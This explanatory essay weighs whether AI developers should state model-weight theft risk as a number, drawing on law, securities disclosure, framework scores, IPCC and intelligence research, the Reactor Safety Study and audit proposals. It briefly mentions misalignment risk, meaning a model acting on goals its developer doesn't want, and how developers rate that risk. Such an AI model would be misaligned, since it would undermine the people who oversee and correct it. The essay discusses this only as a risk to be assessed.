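The same figure could also dissuade a board from buying protection. If a board counts only the $200 billion its own company has at stake, it should buy maximal protection only when the breach probability is above 11.9%. Directors who heard theft described as "a serious risk" might agree to pay for that protection, then change their minds on learning that the probability was 5%. An accurate number helps people pursue their own interests, which may differ from the aims of the person presenting it.

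### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring a numerical probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) explains that developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, a document that sets out how the company manages severe risks. The Code, published in July 2025, requires them to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they may do so in words, and its examples include "moderate". For security, they must say which attackers their protections are meant to stop, but they don't have to say how often those attackers would succeed.

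California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights. The law is concerned with "foreseeable and material" risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, but it sets no numerical threshold for the probability. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect at the start of 2027, impose similar duties to publish a framework and report serious incidents, and a developer can meet these duties without estimating a breach probability. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

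California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to avoid numbers, because a promise to keep the breach probability below 1% a year is easier to enforce than a promise of "strong protections".

In its legislative proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) doesn't ask for a breach probability either. It wants the law to require security "scaled to the consequences of compromise", so the security required would depend on the size of the loss, as it does in the argument for maximal protection. Developers would describe their security publicly in general terms and give a government agency the details on request. They would also test their own defences regularly and report the types of weakness they found.

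One part of the proposal could improve future estimates. Under SB 53, theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Anthropic's definition would cover any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights, and developers would have to report it within 15 days. The reports would gradually build the record of thefts that analysts lack, although they would miss any theft that the developer didn't notice.

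### What a listed company must tell investors

American securities law has a test that combines probability with the size of a loss. In 1977 and 1978, a company called Basic publicly denied that it was in merger talks when it was. Shareholders who had sold before the merger sued, and in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) the Supreme Court had to decide whether the talks were material, meaning important enough to a reasonable investor that the company could not mislead people about them. The Court said that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its likely magnitude for the company, and refused to set a fixed threshold for either.

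A company rarely needs a precise estimate to apply this test, even though it resembles a calculation of expected loss. Suppose a theft would destroy a developer worth $200 billion. The expected loss is $4 billion a year if the annual breach probability is 2% and $60 billion if it is 30%, and a reasonable investor would want to know about either. Magnitude in this test also means harm to the company, so harm to the public matters only if it comes back to the company, for example through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation.

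A company that sells shares to the public must describe the main risks of investing in it, but it can do so entirely in words, without giving probabilities. If someone steals its model's weights, rules from 2023 generally require it to disclose the theft within four business days of deciding that the theft is material. After a theft, it can't simply keep warning that one "could" happen. In 2021, a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, partly because the company had repeated its earlier risk warnings without mentioning a security flaw it had already discovered.

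Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, with 93 pages of risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". SecurityWeek's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports another warning, that models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place.

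These warnings are frank for a share offering, but it is hard to see how an investor would price them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the filing downplays the danger considerably and calls such documents mostly repetitive boilerplate. A long list of dangers protects a company from the charge that it hid one, but without probabilities, investors can't tell from the list which dangers to worry about.

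### What developers publish

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores run from 0%, for a framework that doesn't mention the subject, to 100%. One researcher scored each criterion, and two others checked the scores for consistency. Several criteria concern containment, which includes protecting weights from theft. The table shows whether each framework describes the security that a dangerous model needs, whether it puts a number on that security, and whether it gives proof that the company's measures are sufficient.

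| Company | Security described | Security quantified | Proof that measures suffice | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 10% | 25% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 0% | 25% | 33% |
| G42 | 90% | 0% | 10% | 24% |
| Meta | 75% | 0% | 10% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 50% | 25% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 0% | 10% | 18% |
| Amazon | 50% | 0% | 50% | 18% |
| xAI | 25% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
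| NVIDIA | 25% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Magic | 50% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 25% | 0% | 10% | 8% |

Ten of the twelve companies score zero for quantifying the security they need. Google DeepMind's 50% is generous, because it earned the score by citing RAND's security levels, which contain no probabilities. G42, an Emirati company, gives the best description, saying that thieves should be "highly unlikely" to obtain the weights, but that could mean a 1% or a 15% chance. No company states the maximum risk it will accept as a probability multiplied by a loss.

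The scores measure what companies have written, and a company may protect its weights better or worse than its framework suggests. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped to write G42's framework and favours quantitative risk management, so frameworks with numbers score higher on their criteria. They also assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. These limitations don't affect the main finding, because anyone can check whether a framework contains a number.

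Anthropic now also publishes regular assessments of the risks from its models. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in February and rated four risks in words, from "very low" to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Its appendix on weight security lists attackers and controls but gives no probability of theft. The report concludes that Anthropic's work passes "a societal cost-benefit test", which is a surprisingly quantitative claim to base on verbal risk ratings.

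By August, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that a model acts on goals its developer doesn't want, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers could tell that the risk had risen, but not whether it had doubled or increased tenfold.

The August report also contains a formula for this risk. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post on the report, explains that Anthropic divides misalignment into types and treats the risk from each type as a product of three terms. It then rates most of the terms in words, such as "somewhat low", and leaves one without a rating. Readers have to turn the words into numbers to multiply them, and the result can be much vaguer than the words themselves. If "low" means anything from 1%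 to 10%, the product of two low terms is between 0.01% and 1%, and the product of three is between 0.0001% and 0.1%.

But outsiders can challenge a risk rating given in words. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, did so in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The February report had rated the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research as "very low". METR saw some unpublished material and concluded that the report didn't adequately support that rating. It could judge the argument without knowing exactly what "very low" meant.

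### How people read words and numbers

The best evidence against verbal ratings comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its probability words fixed meanings, such as below 33% for "unlikely" and below 10% for "very unlikely". Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed members of the American public sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the words were meant to convey. People read the words as closer to 50% than the panel intended, and their readings varied with their politics and their views on climate change. When a numerical range appeared beside each word, people agreed more with one another and with the panel's definitions, whatever their views. Budescu and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern in 24 countries.

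The security chief in the example could easily cause this kind of confusion. On the IPCC's scale, the expert who estimates a 2% breach probability and the one who estimates 30% could both truthfully tell the board that theft is "unlikely". With a $200 billion loss, strong protection is the better choice at 2% and maximal protection is better at 30%. "Very unlikely" would rule out 30%, but a director who read it as 15% would vote for maximal protection when the intended meaning called for strong protection.

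Professionals misunderstand one another too. In 1951, American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the analysts, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but found that a senior official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

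People may understand numbers better than words without making better decisions with them. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) gave national security professionals hypothetical decisions with the probabilities in either words or numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering more information. That is encouraging for people who want boards to be careful, but the delay could be harmful if the board already knows enough to act. With a $10 trillion loss and a breach probability of 5%, each year of further study under strong protection has an expected cost $190.5 billion higher than a year of maximal protection. In the same experiments, people who had to produce numerical estimates themselves became more overconfident, especially the worst estimators.

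No published study appears to have measured whether boards spend more on security when they see a breach probability than when they see a word or a coloured chart. The only evidence is indirect. Analytics reports that managers ultimately want probabilities and costs, but also that surveys of security professionals suggest many decision-makers choose methods that make them more confident without improving their results. If so, a board may welcome a breach probability without benefiting from it.

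### The Reactor Safety Study

American nuclear regulators have already tried to persuade the public with precise odds. In 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Very few serious reactor accidents had happened, so the team broke possible accidents into steps, such as a burst pipe followed by a failed pump, estimated the probability of each step, and combined the estimates. The team put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

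The study's executive summary made the results easy for anyone to understand by comparing them with other risks. It estimated that the chance of an accident at any of 100 reactors killing 1,000 or more people was one in a million per year, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many. Supporters of nuclear power quoted this comparison, and critics attacked it.

In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported that it couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. It was sure the study had greatly understated the uncertainty, partly because of poor data and weak statistics. It also thought the executive summary described the study poorly and had lent itself to misuse. In January 1979, the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. Two months later, part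 of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

That accident was some evidence against the one-in-20,000 figure, but it didn't settle the question. American commercial reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years in total. In 500 reactor-years, the chance of at least one melted core would be about 2.5% if the study was right and about 39%, or about 16 times as high, if the true rate was one in 1,000 per reactor-year. This comparison was possible only because the study gave a number.

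The Commission lost faith in the study's overall figure, but regulators later relied heavily on similar analyses to find a plant's weak points. Lewis's group had praised the study's method of tracing accidents step by step and recommended that regulators use that method more widely. The study had also drawn attention to small leaks and operator mistakes, both of which contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island.

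An AI developer that published a breach probability would be in a weaker position than Rasmussen's team, because pumps fail often enough for engineers to count the failures and, unlike thieves, can't adapt. The Reactor Safety Study gave its accident probabilities a margin of error of a factor of five in each direction, and the reviewers thought that far too narrow. The same margin around a breach probability of 5% runs from 1% to 25%, a range that includes the 11.9% switching point. A summary that quoted only the 5% would hide that the evidence supports either strong or maximal protection.

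### Holding someone to a number

The case for using numbers to hold people accountable is stronger than the case for using them to persuade, because it doesn't depend on the first estimate being right. When someone states a probability, others can see if it turns out to be wrong or is later changed. Stelling and colleagues give an example from Google DeepMind. One version of its framework set a threshold at a model that substantially sped up AI research, "e.g. 2x" compared with the rate from 2020 to 2024. The next version dropped the figure and compared the speed with "historical rates". Because the earlier version had included a number, outsiders could see that the standard had become vaguer.

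Companies can remove numbers before anyone holds them to account. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version left out. By then, xAI's Grok 4 model had exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The draft was embarrassing for xAI but not binding, and other companies may have concluded that it is safer not to publish a threshold.

Lawsuits create a similar incentive. Suppose a developer's board reads an estimate that the chance of theft is 5%, decides that maximal protection isn't worth the money to shareholders, and then loses the weights. Victims' lawyers would show the document to a jury. In experiments with mock jurors, the economist W. Kip Viscusi (2000) found that people tended to punish companies for weighing safety costs against lives, even when the analysis was careful. A developer's lawyers might therefore advise it not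 to estimate the breach probability, or at least not to write it down. A rule requiring every developer to produce an estimate would remove the advantage of not having one, but developers would still be tempted to make it low.

Inside the company, a security chief may be tempted to overstate the probability of a breach. If directors will pay for maximal protection only when that probability is above 11.9%, a security chief who wants the protection has a reason to report 15% whatever the evidence suggests. Directors who realise this will learn nothing from the estimate. A verbal rating would have the same problem, since the security chief could just as easily choose "severe".

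A track record would give the number more weight. Analytics describes how Hubbard trains experts until the things they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. A board could ask its security team to predict the results of every penetration test in advance. A good record would give directors some reason to trust the team's other estimates, though not its guesses about a foreign intelligence service's plans. The team would also have less opportunity to exaggerate, because the testers would expose any exaggeration within weeks.

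Audits can also hold a developer to account, whether it describes its risks in words or numbers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts with access to confidential information check AI companies' claims about safety and security, including their protection against model theft. The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely largely on what the company tells them, and at the highest they can rule out serious deception. The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for leading companies and says the top two aren't yet feasible.

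An auditor can check whether two people really must approve access to the weights, which is more useful than knowing that the company rates its own risk as "very low". Neither the auditor nor the company can observe the true breach probability, but the auditor can examine how the company made its estimate and whether the estimate changed just before a budget meeting. Under the proposal, the public could receive a shortened report, while the board and in some cases a regulator received the full one. This arrangement suits breach probabilities because publishing an estimate for each path would show thieves which path the developer considers weakest.
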